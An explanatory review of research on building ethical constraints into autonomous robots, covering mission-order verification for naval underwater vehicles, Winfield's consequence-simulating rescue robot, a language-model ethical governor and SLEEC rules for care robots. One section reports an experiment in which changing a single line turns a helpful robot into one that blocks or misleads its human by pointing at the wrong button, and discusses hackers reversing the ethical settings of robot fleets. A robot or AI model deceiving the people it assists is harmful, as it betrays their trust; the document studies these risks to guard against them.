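An underwater vehicle may be out of radio contact for hours, so people can make decisions for it only before launch. Don Brutzman, Duane Davis, Curtis Blais and Robert McGhee of the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, designed a control method for this situation. They write ethical limits into the vehicle's orders instead of giving it an ethical component like Arkin's governor. An officer checks every branch of those orders and takes responsibility for them.

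Navies already rely on orders and rules of engagement to constrain military units under loose supervision, as Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) point out in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*. They see no reason why a robot should need a new kind of moral reasoning to follow the same kind of instructions. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's project page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, the aim is confidence that distant vehicles "will do what they are told to do" and nothing that their orders forbid.

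### A submarine's chain of command in software

The vehicles use a 1993 design called the *Rational Behavior Model*, which divides the software into three levels that correspond to the crew of a submarine. The *execution level* corresponds to the sailors at the controls and moves the rudders, diving planes and propellers in real time. The *tactical level* corresponds to the officers of the watch. It combines those movements into behaviours such as holding a depth or searching an area. It also keeps a model of the surroundings, so it is the first level to detect that a limit may be broken. The *strategic level* corresponds to the captain, but it has no information about time, position or speed. It starts a goal, waits for the tactical level to report how the goal ended, and looks up the next one.

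In the 1990s, the school's first vehicle, Phoenix, had a more ambitious top level, which inferred its actions from rules and facts. All its missions in the water succeeded. But nobody could prove beforehand that a set of rules would produce the right actions, and a hidden contradiction among them could have made the vehicle unpredictable. Its successor, Aries, followed a fixed chart of goals, which let the researchers check every possible outcome. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) reports that neither vehicle had ethical constraints in its mission software.

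### A mission to search and sample

In the 2013 version, each goal ended in success or failure, and breaking a constraint counted as failure. By 2018 the group had added a third outcome, an impending constraint violation, so that the orders could treat it differently from an ordinary failure. For example, a vehicle that finds nothing in one area should usually try the next, but a vehicle whose sonar has failed probably should not.

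The group calls the resulting chart, together with the program that steps through it, a *mission execution automaton*. Its core is a function:

δ(goal, outcome) = next goal

The group's standard example has five goals. The table shows the vehicle returning home if a violation is imminent during goal 2 or 3, which is an assumption. The other entries follow the group's orders and test runs.

| Goal | Success | Failure | Impending violation |
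|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
| 2. Take a sample in Area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
| 4. Meet a second vehicle in Area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Return to base | Mission complete | Abort | Abort |

Six constraints apply while the vehicle pursues these goals:

- It must know its position accurately enough (whole mission).
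- All safety equipment must work (whole mission).
- All mission systems must work (goals 1 to 3).
- It must stay 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep (goals 1 to 4).
- It must be able to detect vessels on the surface within 5,000 metres (whole mission).
- It must keep at least 1,000 metres from any vessel it detects.

These constraints can conflict. A vehicle 400 metres from a shipping lane and 30 metres down satisfies the fourth constraint. But if it relies on satellite fixes to correct its position, it must either surface for one, which breaks the fourth constraint, or stay down until its position error breaks the first. It can avoid both by moving 600 metres further from the lane before it surfaces, but the tactical level has to plan that move in time.

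In the simplest run, where every step succeeds, the vehicle searches Area A, takes its sample, searches Area B, meets the other vehicle, returns to base and reports the mission complete.

In another of the group's test runs, every goal ends in an impending violation. With a broken sonar, for example, the vehicle could no longer detect ships at 5,000 metres, so it would abandon the search of Area A and go on to the rendezvous, as the table directs. The same constraint applies there, so the vehicle would turn for home. But the constraint also covers the return, so the mission would abort. The orders do not specify whether an aborted vehicle should surface, drift or settle on the seabed. An officer who rehearses this run on shore can correct the orders before launch, which is a good argument for the method.

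### Rehearsing every branch

In a rehearsal, a tester plays the part of the vehicle. The program issues a goal, the tester types success, failure or constraint, and the program issues the next goal. A real vehicle would send the strategic level the same three responses, so the rehearsal tests the actual mission logic. The program that steps through the chart takes 14 lines of Prolog, a logic programming language, and the example mission takes 28.

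One can count the possible runs by working backwards from the return to base, which can end in three ways. The rendezvous can also end in three ways, all followed by the return, so there are 9 possible runs from the rendezvous onward. The search of Area B leads to the rendezvous in two cases and straight home in one, which gives 9 + 9 + 3 = 21 runs. There are 21 + 3 + 3 = 27 runs from sampling onward, and 27 + 21 + 9 = 57 for the whole mission. If each step could end only in success or failure, the mission would have 18 possible runs.

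An officer can go through 57 runs in about an hour. But if ten goals always followed one another regardless of outcome, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs, which would take 41 days nonstop at one a minute. A computer could try them all in seconds, but the officer would then have to trust a summary. Checking each arrow in the chart separately would take only 30 checks but could easily miss a problem like the vehicle that may not return, because each arrow in that run looks sensible on its own.

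The count is finite only because the chart has no loops. The tactical level does use loops when, for example, the vehicle searches unknown terrain by moving forward, backing out of dead ends and trying again. Nobody can test that behavior on every possible seabed. The group therefore sets a time limit. A search that runs past it counts as a failure, and the mission follows the chart's arrow for failure.

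### What the ontology check adds

Before the rehearsal, a program checks the orders against an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary with rules about how its terms relate. For example, a mission must start with exactly one goal, and a goal may not have two successors for the same outcome. The most useful rule is that a vehicle should receive a mission only if it can achieve every goal and recognise an impending violation of every constraint. A vehicle whose sonar reaches 3,000 metres fails this test for the example mission, even if the orders are clear.

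That rule is also the hardest to automate. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020) lists both its halves as impossible to express in description logic, the formal language behind the ontology. Programs that reason in this language also treat a missing fact as unknown rather than false, so they report no error when nobody has recorded the sonar's range. Ordinary software could make these checks by going through the constraints one at a time.

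The ontology also sets no minimum number of constraints, so orders with no ethical limits can pass, because the check covers only contradictions and structural gaps. The 2020 study proposes additional queries to test whether the orders contain what the rules of engagement require, but a person has to write those queries and know which requirements to check.

### Events that a supervisor cannot prevent

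In the 1980s Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a general theory of such charts, the *supervisory control of discrete events*. A discrete event is something that happens at a particular moment, such as a ship arriving or a pump failing. Their supervisor observes the events and can disable some of them, but others happen whether it likes them or not. Suppose a vehicle must never be on the surface while a ship is near:

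| Situation | The supervisor can disable | It cannot disable |
|---|---|---|
| Submerged, no ship near | Surfacing | A ship arriving |
| Submerged, ship near | Surfacing | The ship leaving |
| On the surface, no ship near | Diving | A ship arriving |

The supervisor has to disable surfacing when a ship is near, but a ship may also arrive while the vehicle is already on the surface. That makes the third situation unsafe even though it breaks no rule. The supervisor therefore has to disable surfacing in the first situation too, which means this vehicle can never surface. For the same reason, the corridor robot's safe set left out some states from which the robot could no longer stop in time.

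Ramadge and Wonham call a specification *controllable* if

KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K

Here K contains every permitted sequence of events along with its beginnings, Σᵤ contains the events that the supervisor cannot disable, and L contains every sequence that the system can produce. If an event in Σᵤ can follow a sequence in K, the resulting sequence must also be in K. When a specification fails this test, the theory gives a method for finding the largest part of it that passes.

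In the Monterey design, the strategic level cannot prevent the events of success, failure or impending violation. It controls only which goal comes next. But Ramadge and Wonham calculate the supervisor from a model that includes the ships, whereas the Monterey planner draws the chart by hand and then tests it. The ontology also covers only whether a vehicle can recognise an impending violation, not whether it can still avoid it.

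### Four naval scenarios

The 2020 study, which the arms manufacturer Raytheon funded, applied the method to four situations of increasing difficulty.

| Scenario | What the vehicle does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Finds the sailor and keeps track until rescue | Watch from nearby and take manual control if necessary |
| Lifeboat | Follows a lifeboat beyond the horizon and relays messages | Give instructions in advance in case contact is lost |
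| Pirates | Warns boats attacking a merchant ship and fights them if provoked | Confirm who is who and authorise lethal force |
| Hospital ship | Guards a fleet against attack | Confirm who is who and authorise lethal force |

In the last scenario, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's signals. In one version, the defending robots detect the signals and attack, which is a war crime. In the other, the robots first compare the signals with the other information they have about the ship, and may not fire without a person's permission. They hold fire, raise the alarm and look for the real enemy.

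Brutzman and colleagues conclude that ethical control makes for better warfighting. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because the designers left the identity check and the human permission out of the first version. It also does not show that real software would detect the deception, or that an officer who believed missiles were coming would refuse permission. A rule that protects a hospital ship can also protect an attacker who looks harmless. The researchers cite the bombing of the USS Cole in 2000, when attackers came alongside in a disguised small boat, and note that the rules of engagement hindered the crew's response.

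The pirate scenario was difficult for the method because the vehicle has to keep warning, watching and reassessing. Its chart therefore needs loops, and a chart with loops has no finite list of runs to rehearse. Capping the number of repetitions would make the list finite, but longer than it would be without loops. The study recommends such stopping conditions but leaves how to define them precisely in the mission language to future work.

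By the time of the study, people had stepped through an eight-phase version of the sailor-overboard mission in simulation, but automated testing of every branch and trials at sea were still to come. The study also proposed four levels of qualification for robots, modelled on how sailors qualify for their duties. A follow-on project, described in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman and Blais, 2021), turned to repeatable ways of evaluating missions. An undated project flyer by Brutzman, of the same title, names field experiments as a goal of the work.

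### Late warnings and unforeseen situations

The scheme depends on the tactical level giving the right answer early enough. Suppose a ship heads straight for the vehicle at 10 metres per second, and the vehicle can manage 2. If the vehicle turns away at the best angle when the ship is R metres off, the ship will pass at a distance of R × 2/10. Turning at 5,000 metres keeps the vehicle 1,000 metres clear, the minimum permitted. If it turns only when the ship is 2,000 metres away, the ship will come within 400 metres. Against a ship doing 12 metres per second, even turning at 5,000 metres, as soon as the vehicle can detect the ship, gives a clearance of only 833 metres. The vehicle would still satisfy the ontology, because it can detect ships at 5,000 metres and measure their distance.

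The group replies that the chart already allows for failures at the tactical level, but this is true only of failures that the vehicle detects or that run into the time limit. If the tactical level wrongly reports success, the mission takes the wrong branch. Rehearsals can't reveal this problem because the tester's answers are correct by definition.

Planners also have to foresee what the vehicle will meet. Brutzman and colleagues discuss an enemy submarine that escapes into a protected marine reserve. The pursuing vehicle either returns to base or refers the decision to its commanders. This works because planners can mark the reserve on a chart. But the search-and-sample vehicle might come across a capsized dinghy with people clinging to it. Its orders don't mention rescue, and if it classifies the dinghy as a vessel, the sixth constraint requires it to stay a kilometre away.

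In 2013 the group argued that such problems are rarer underwater, where there are few civilians. That is a fair point about submarines, but all four scenarios of 2020 involve people or ships on the surface. The group argues more convincingly that a machine that derives its actions from general principles would be worse, because it may do something nobody expected, and no officer can honestly accept responsibility for that beforehand. If an officer cannot understand a mission well enough to approve it, the group would have someone rewrite the orders. This is persuasive for a survey of the seabed, but less so for a rescue, where people could die if officers refuse to launch until the orders cover everything.

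Written orders may keep people in control of a vehicle they aren't supervising. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) distinguishes systems that extend their users' will from systems onto which users offload it, and argues that the first kind can remain under meaningful human control even without supervision. The search-and-sample vehicle fits the first description fairly well. The pirate mission is harder to place, because its vehicle may lose contact just when it needs permission to fire. If the commander insists on giving permission at the time, the merchant crew may go undefended. The study also allows authorisation in advance, but then the vehicle has to judge whether the boats it encounters are the ones the commander meant.

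## Winfield's robot that simulates consequences before acting

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot that predicts what will happen to those around it. It can leave its own task, or even risk a collision, to keep somebody out of danger. It needs no order to help a particular person, unlike the underwater vehicle from Monterey, which can rescue people only if its orders provide for it.

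### Thirty simulations every half second

The predictions come from a *consequence engine*, a simulator that runs alongside the robot's normal controller. According to Winfield, it contains a model of the surroundings, models of the robot and of others nearby, and an exact copy of the robot's controller. It repeats four steps:

1. Take the current positions and headings of the robot and everyone else.
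2. Simulate one of the robot's possible next actions for ten seconds.
3. Score the resulting danger to the robot and to each person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. Do the same for the other actions, then pass the scores to the controller, which picks one.

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, enough to test thirty actions for ten seconds each. Each action was a move to a point on a grid covering a square metre. Looking twice as far ahead would have halved the number of actions it could test in that time. Stanford's cars also predict before acting, but they use equations to search for the best plan, whereas Winfield's engine simulates each option and compares the results.

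The simulator needed more computing power than the robot had, so it ran on a laptop connected by WiFi. A camera system supplied everyone's positions, and the team programmed the layout of the arena in advance.

### Four actions and a hole in the ground

Suppose the robot and a person are both heading for a hole, and the robot has four possible actions.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
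|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action with the lowest danger score for the person. Here that is "ahead right", although two other actions would keep the robot perfectly safe. If every action scored 10 for the person, the robot would keep itself safe instead of pointlessly following the person into the hole.

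Arkin's governor defaults to doing nothing, but in this example standing still is one of the worst options. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues conclude that an ethical component should generate its own actions as well as veto the main controller's.

The rule also allows the robot to cause a collision to prevent a worse accident, which Responsibility-Sensitive Safety forbids. This is easier to defend here than on a road, because the person the robot bumps is the one who would otherwise fall.

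The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, quoted by Robohub, thinks the robot is ethical in a limited sense. Consequences carry some weight in almost any moral theory, so the robot takes account of one kind of moral consideration, even if it can't be relied on to choose the right action overall. Winfield counts it as an explicit agent in Moor's scheme, but also calls it an "ethical zombie" because it has to follow its rule and cannot justify its choices.

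### The rescue experiments

For the experiments, the team marked out a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second robot stood in for the person. It could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it at about 7 centimetres per second, but it turned away from anything that came close.

The rescuing robot used a weighted sum instead of the simple rule. Each point on the grid scored higher the nearer it was to the robot's goal. When the simulation predicted danger to someone, points near that person received a larger bonus. Rescue took priority only because its weight was large enough, as with the penalties in Stanford's cars.

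On its own, the robot drove round the hole every time. When a second robot acted as a proxy human, the first started towards its goal, but turned aside when its simulation showed the second falling into the hole, and drove into its path. In every run, the second robot then veered away from the hole and the first went back to its task.

These runs show that the loop is fast enough to control a real robot. They are much weaker evidence about people, because the designers had programmed the proxy to turn away whenever something approached. Somebody looking at a phone might stumble forwards instead. The engine also assumed that the proxy would keep moving in a straight line. This was nearly true, and updating the prediction every half second corrected the small errors.

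The team then added a second proxy human, which started at the same distance from the hole as the first. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) reports that in 33 runs, the robot saved one of the two in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14. Videos of the failures showed that it had time to save one. Instead it did what Winfield calls dithering, starting towards one proxy, turning towards the other almost immediately and reaching neither.

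### Hysteresis and the cost of commitment

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, attribute the dithering to a lack of memory. The engine started afresh every half second, with no record of which rescue was under way. Starting afresh helped with one proxy, because old errors disappeared, but with two proxies it allowed tiny changes in position to reverse the decision.

The choice lacked what control engineers call *hysteresis*, a margin by which a new option must beat the current one before the controller switches. A thermostat set to 20 degrees may turn the heating on at 19 and off at 21 to avoid constant switching at 20. The aircraft filters that chatter at the edge of the safe set have a similar problem.

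Suppose the robot is midway between two people, four seconds from each, and both will fall in after six seconds. It has two seconds to spare. If it heads toward one person for a second and then turns back for the other, it uses up both spare seconds, because it needs another second to return to where it started. If it turns back any later, it can't reach the second person in time.

Suppose the engine rates the two rescues 8.0 and 7.9, and half a second later 7.9 and 8.0. With a margin of 1, the robot would stay with the first rescue, which prevents dithering. But it would also stay with the first if the second person sped up and the ratings became 7.9 and 8.7, so the margin can also make the robot ignore a real difference between the rescues.

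The most extreme commitment rule would be never to switch, which the 2015 slides describe as "just as bad" as dithering. That seems too harsh for this experiment, since sticking to either proxy would probably have saved one in most of the 14 failed runs. But if the first person noticed the hole and stopped, a robot following this rule would keep heading towards them while the second person fell in. A better rule would release the robot from its commitment as soon as the first danger had passed. It would still allow double rescues, which happened when the robot saved the first proxy quickly and had just enough time to reach the second.

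A commitment rule also favours whoever the sensors register first. Winfield and colleagues deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing which of the two to save, partly because they thought ethicists should decide it. Leaving the rule out still affected the outcome, because small random differences then determined who was saved, and often nobody was. Picking one at random and sticking to the choice would have treated both alike and probably saved someone more often.

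### One line of code

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how easily someone could turn such a robot against the person it helps. They used two humanoid robots, each 60 centimetres tall, with one playing a human and the other her assistant. The human walks to one of two buttons without knowing which is correct. The assistant knows the correct button, and about once a second it predicts the results of five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button.

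The assistant scores where each of them would end up with

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the distance in metres from the wrong button. Standing on the wrong button gives 0.08, and standing a metre away gives more than 0.99. If the human is walking to the wrong button, doing nothing therefore scores 0.08 for her, while pointing at the correct one scores nearly 1. The assistant steps in when the best and worst scores differ by more than 0.2. This margin would not cure dithering, because it does not compare a new choice with the current one.

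Changing the one line that combines the scores produced three different robots. Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016) describes how each behaved.

| Robot | Score it maximises | Human heads for correct button | Human heads for wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's | Does nothing | Points at the correct button |
| Competitive | Its own | Blocks her path | Goes to the correct button itself |
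| Aggressive | Minus the human's | Points at the wrong button | Does nothing |

The rest of the program stayed the same, because helping someone and cheating them require the same predictions. The experiment made cheating easier than it would be in real life, since the human always followed the assistant's pointing. A real person would probably stop trusting the assistant after losing a few games.

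### What model checking proved

A *model checker* is a program that explores every possible run of another program and tests whether a stated property always holds. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the consequence engine so that a model checker could examine it. They replaced the arena with a 5-by-5 grid containing a hole in the middle and two humans, who each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step.

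They proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that if it detected that a human was in danger and had a safe path to that person, the person did not fall in. But they could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because although the first human never did, the second did with a probability of about 72%.

The second human fell because of the robot's first move. Before anybody was in danger, all its safe moves were ethically equal, so it chose the one that took it nearest its goal. That put the hole between the robot and the second human. The engine evaluates only one action at a time, so it can't detect when a harmless move will make a later rescue impossible. The designers of the corridor robot avoided this kind of problem by choosing a smaller safe set.

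Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four together. In every case, the engine chose an action that put a human in the hole only if all four actions did.

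The proof confirms that the engine follows its designers' priorities, but those priorities may be poor. In this version, any harm to a human outranks any harm to the robot, so the robot would drive into the hole to avoid gently bumping into someone. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot express exceptions to this ranking. The engine also adds up the harm to all humans. If a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, it would bump into two bystanders to prevent one fall, but not into three. The total does not depend on whether the bystanders were in danger to begin with.

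Bremner and colleagues later brought verification closer to a working robot by writing the ethical rules in a form that a model checker could take directly from the robot's program. They also added a recorder that logs each decision for people to review. They verified that the ethical component obeyed Asimov's laws, which they used as an example, and they describe the system as the first robot controller with formally verified ethical reasoning. They accept that in an unpredictable world nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons given its information. For example, if the simulator wrongly predicts that a person will stop, the robot can let her fall even though the proof holds.

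### A governor for robot arms

A design from March 2026 judges the description of a task instead of simulating its results. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on short descriptions of acts labelled morally acceptable or unacceptable. *Neuro-symbolic* means that the design combines a neural network with explicit rules. The network estimates the probability p that a task is unsafe, and a formula turns this into a risk score:

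R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V

U is the network's uncertainty (1 minus the probability of the more likely label), and V is the variance of the two probabilities. If R reaches a threshold, the governor cancels the task and moves the arm to a safe pose.

The governor would make the same decisions without the two extra terms. With only two labels, p determines both U and V, and R always rises with p, from about 0.1 when p is 0 to 0.4 when p is 0.5 and 0.7 when p is 1. Any threshold on R is therefore equivalent to some threshold on p.

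The table shows how the network classified 2,782 test descriptions.

| Correct label | Judged acceptable | Judged unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1,173 | 324 |
| Unacceptable | 419 | 866 |

The network was 73% accurate, but it missed 33% of the unacceptable cases and raised false alarms on 22% of the acceptable ones. The researchers call the governor a conservative safety filter, but a conservative filter should miss fewer dangers, even if it raises more false alarms. The network had also partly memorised its training examples. Its error measure fell from 0.62 to below 0.05 on those examples but rose from 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on new ones.

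The trials with the arm used simulated tasks, and the governor received only descriptions of them. A description such as "Hand over the scissors" does not indicate whether the person is waiting with an open hand or bending down in front of the arm. The researchers intend the governor to work alongside ordinary physical safety controls, which is the only sensible way to use it.

### The case against ethical robots

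In 2025 Winfield gave a talk on how to make an ethical robot "and why we probably shouldn't". He said there were still no ethical robots in real use, and that ethics for the people who build robots was a much more pressing concern. *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018) gives his main objections. A dishonest manufacturer might program robots to exploit their users. Users or technicians might change a robot's ethical settings, by mistake or on purpose. Worst of all, hackers might reverse the settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars.

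In 2016 Winfield thought that the benefits far outweighed the risks, and proposed that robots check their ethical rules with a secure server. By 2018 he doubted that this would stop a determined attacker, who could steal the keys. In the 2018 version, a robot that failed the check would carry on without its ethical rules, so an attacker could disable them just by blocking the connection.

Other researchers still want robots that reason about ethics. *Welcome to FEAR 2025* (2025), from the Formal Ethical Agents and Robots (FEAR) workshop, cites concerns about robots in workplaces, homes and hospitals. Scallan (2026) writes about the group's tutorial in *Don’t fear, the machine ethicists are here*.

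An attacker could turn a driverless car into a weapon even if it had no ethical rules, because any such car has to predict where pedestrians will be to avoid them, and those predictions could be used to hit them. This is one reply to Winfield, who argues that leaving out the rules would make the car much harder to turn into a weapon. His argument works better for the assistant in the button game, which also needs to predict how a person will respond to advice. A robot that only avoids bumping into people doesn't need that ability, so adding it creates a new way to mislead people.

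Designers can also limit what a corrupted robot could do. If separate hardware caps its speed and force, as on a factory arm, a hacker who reversed its ethical rules could not make it strike anyone hard. A force limit would still let a small robot nudge somebody away from a hole, whereas a total ban on contact would also prevent rescues. The limit would not stop the robot from pointing at the wrong button.

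This solution does not work for cars, which can't nudge anyone harmlessly at ordinary speeds. Winfield's worry about hacking is therefore strongest for cars, though he noted in 2016 that designers may have to give them ethical rules anyway. A car that can either brake behind a stopped van or swerve towards a cyclist needs software to choose between them, and its designers have to protect that software from attackers whether or not they call it ethical.

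## Care robots that enforce social, legal and ethical rules

Winfield's robot steps in when its simulator predicts that somebody will get hurt. But a robot that helps people dress can wrong them without injuring them, for instance by undressing them in front of a window or ignoring a refusal. Researchers at the University of York and elsewhere try to prevent such wrongs with *SLEEC rules* (short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). A SLEEC rule has a trigger, a required response, a list of exceptions and sometimes a time limit.

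### From a principle to a rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, derive the rules in five stages, using a dressing robot as their example:

1. Choose the principles that matter for the robot's job, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm. Townsend and colleagues start from seven duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, which they do not rank, and add principles from law, professional codes and local custom.
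2. For each principle, find a stand-in that the robot can detect or carry out, and write a first rule. Assent can stand in for autonomy, because the robot can recognise a spoken yes or no.
3. Look for ways in which the rule threatens another principle.
4. Decide which principle matters more in that situation.
5. Add an exception, then take the longer rule back to the third stage.

Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers are all supposed to take part. They stop when another round would add nothing useful, even if the list of exceptions is incomplete. Townsend and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for every conceivable circumstance.

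No sensor could measure consent in the hospital corridor, so in the second stage the robot listens for a yes instead. However, a confused or frightened person may say yes without consenting.

### Opening the curtains

Under the first version of the curtain rule, the robot opens the curtains when the user asks. This respects the user's autonomy but may expose them if they are undressed, so under the first exception the robot keeps the curtains closed in that case and explains why. A refusal could badly upset some people, so under a second exception the robot opens the curtains anyway if the user is highly distressed.

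Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translated this rule into logic. They argue that "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" strictly leaves open what happens when the user is undressed, so each exception has to specify a response. With a for "the user asks", d for "dressed" and h for "highly distressed", the rule becomes

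a ∧ d → open

a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → keep closed and explain

a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → open

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "requires the robot to".

| User who asks | Not highly distressed | Highly distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed | Opens the curtains | Opens the curtains |
| Undressed | Keeps them closed and explains | Opens the curtains |

The order of the exceptions matters because a later exception applies only when all the earlier ones do. If the designers listed distress first and undress second, the robot would open the curtains for an undressed user who was calm but refuse if the user was highly distressed.

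The rule also covers only requests, so it does not make the robot close curtains that are already open when the user starts to undress. Townsend and colleagues have a separate rule that the robot closes the curtains when it dresses somebody, except on the third floor or above. The two rules conflict if a highly distressed user on the ground floor asks for open curtains halfway through dressing, because one requires open curtains and the other requires closed ones.

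### Rules that conflict or repeat each other

In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) present a tool that finds such problems before anyone installs the rules. People write the rules in a notation close to English in which each statement has only one meaning, and the tool searches for sequences of events that satisfy every rule.

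Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is underdressed. A second rule forbids opening them for 40 minutes after any request. When a dressed user asks, the robot cannot obey both rules, because the ban lasts past the 30-minute deadline.

Two other rules would make the 30-minute rule redundant. One requires the robot to respond to a request by sending a signal to open the curtains, again unless the user is underdressed. The other requires the curtains to open within 20 minutes of the signal. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which describes the tool, defines a rule as redundant if removing it would not allow any new behaviour. A redundant rule does no immediate harm, but it can confuse people later. If somebody extended the 20 minutes to 40, the forgotten 30-minute rule would set the deadline again.

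Rules can also prevent something desirable. If the robot must call for support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, it has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so it can't keep the person company for half an hour.

Feng and colleagues report 62 problems among 233 rules from nine projects, or about one for every four. The rule writers included an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, but all of them also co-wrote the paper, so the results don't show how well a nurse or a patient could use the tool.

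Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a higher-stakes conflict for a robot that helps people with mild impairments at home. When a smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call the emergency services within two minutes. When it finds somebody on the floor, it must call within four minutes, but if the person does not assent, it must not call for four minutes. If somebody falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the alarm rule requires a call within three minutes of the fall, while the assent rule forbids one until four minutes have passed.

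The original rule also forbade calling for help for an unconscious person, who cannot assent. Calinescu and colleagues limit the ban to people who respond, so the robot needs a way to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and looking for a reaction. They also shorten the ban to one minute to resolve the conflict with the smoke alarm.

The shorter ban is not a very good solution. It protects a refusal for only a minute, even when there is no fire, and it can still conflict with the duty to call if the alarm comes first. Suppose the person falls and refuses help 90 seconds after the alarm, before the robot has called. The ban then lasts until two and a half minutes after the alarm, half a minute past the deadline. An explicit exception for fire would solve both problems, and Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority when they describe the robot's software in operation.

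They also check the robot's design against its rules. In their example, a model checker finds that a robot busy fetching pasta ingredients could take five minutes to call for help after a fall, a minute longer than the rule allows.

### SLEEC@run.time

In April 2026, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, presented a supervisory controller that applies the rules while the robot works. The controller, SLEEC@run.time, uses a feedback loop that engineers originally proposed for computer systems that manage themselves:

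1. *Monitor.* The software turns sensor readings into the conditions that the rules mention. A temperature of 26°C or more, for example, becomes "the room is too warm".
2. *Analyse.* It checks which rules and exceptions apply.
3. *Plan.* It lists the resulting obligations, such as closing the door or alerting a nurse.
4. *Execute.* It translates the obligations into tasks and sends them to the robot's main controller, which carries them out in place of what it had planned. The robot must first reach a stable state in which it can safely change tasks.

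The four steps share a knowledge base that includes the rules, which people can replace while the robot is running. The enforcer can order an action that the main controller never proposed, whereas a geofence filter only limits commands that would take a vehicle across the boundary.

De Sanctis and colleagues describe the robot's situation as a point in an "ethical space" with three regions. In the *ethics-respectful* region, no rule calls for action. In the *ethics-critical* region, at least one rule calls for action, and the robot can return to the first region by fulfilling its obligations. In the *ethics-disregarding* region, the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it has no way to return, for example because the rules don't cover the situation.

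This differs from the safe set of a barrier function, which the system should never leave. A care robot enters the critical region whenever a patient pauses between exercises, even though nothing has gone wrong. A more serious weakness is that the enforcer cannot distinguish the first region from a situation that nobody wrote a rule for, since no rule applies in either. De Sanctis and colleagues assume that the rules are complete, but Turing thought a complete set of rules was impossible.

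Their case study is a robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. It has nine rules, including one for training sessions. When a patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions:

- If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them.
- If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen what they would like to do.
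- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

Each exception depends on the earlier ones, so the robot alerts the nurse only if the patient did too few repetitions and has already received encouragement. If a patient completes the set but hurts a knee, the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program. That is a strange choice, because a supervisor is most useful when it doesn't rely on the main program.

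In 750 tests with random combinations of conditions, the enforcer always produced the expected obligation. The expected obligations came from the same rules, so the tests show that the software follows the rules, but not that the rules are good. As printed, another of the nine rules has the robot ask permission to keep a door open only if it has already asked. This is presumably a mistake, but the resulting behaviour would pass a test of this kind.

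The enforcer took 76 milliseconds on average to deliver an obligation, and 104 at most. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 12 centimetres in 76 milliseconds, so the enforcer is fast enough to decide whether to close a door. However, the 76 milliseconds exclude the time the robot needs to reach a stable state. The time spent checking rules roughly quadruples when the number of clauses doubles, but it stayed below about 300 milliseconds for sets of around 300 clauses, far more than the 23 in the rehabilitation robot's set.

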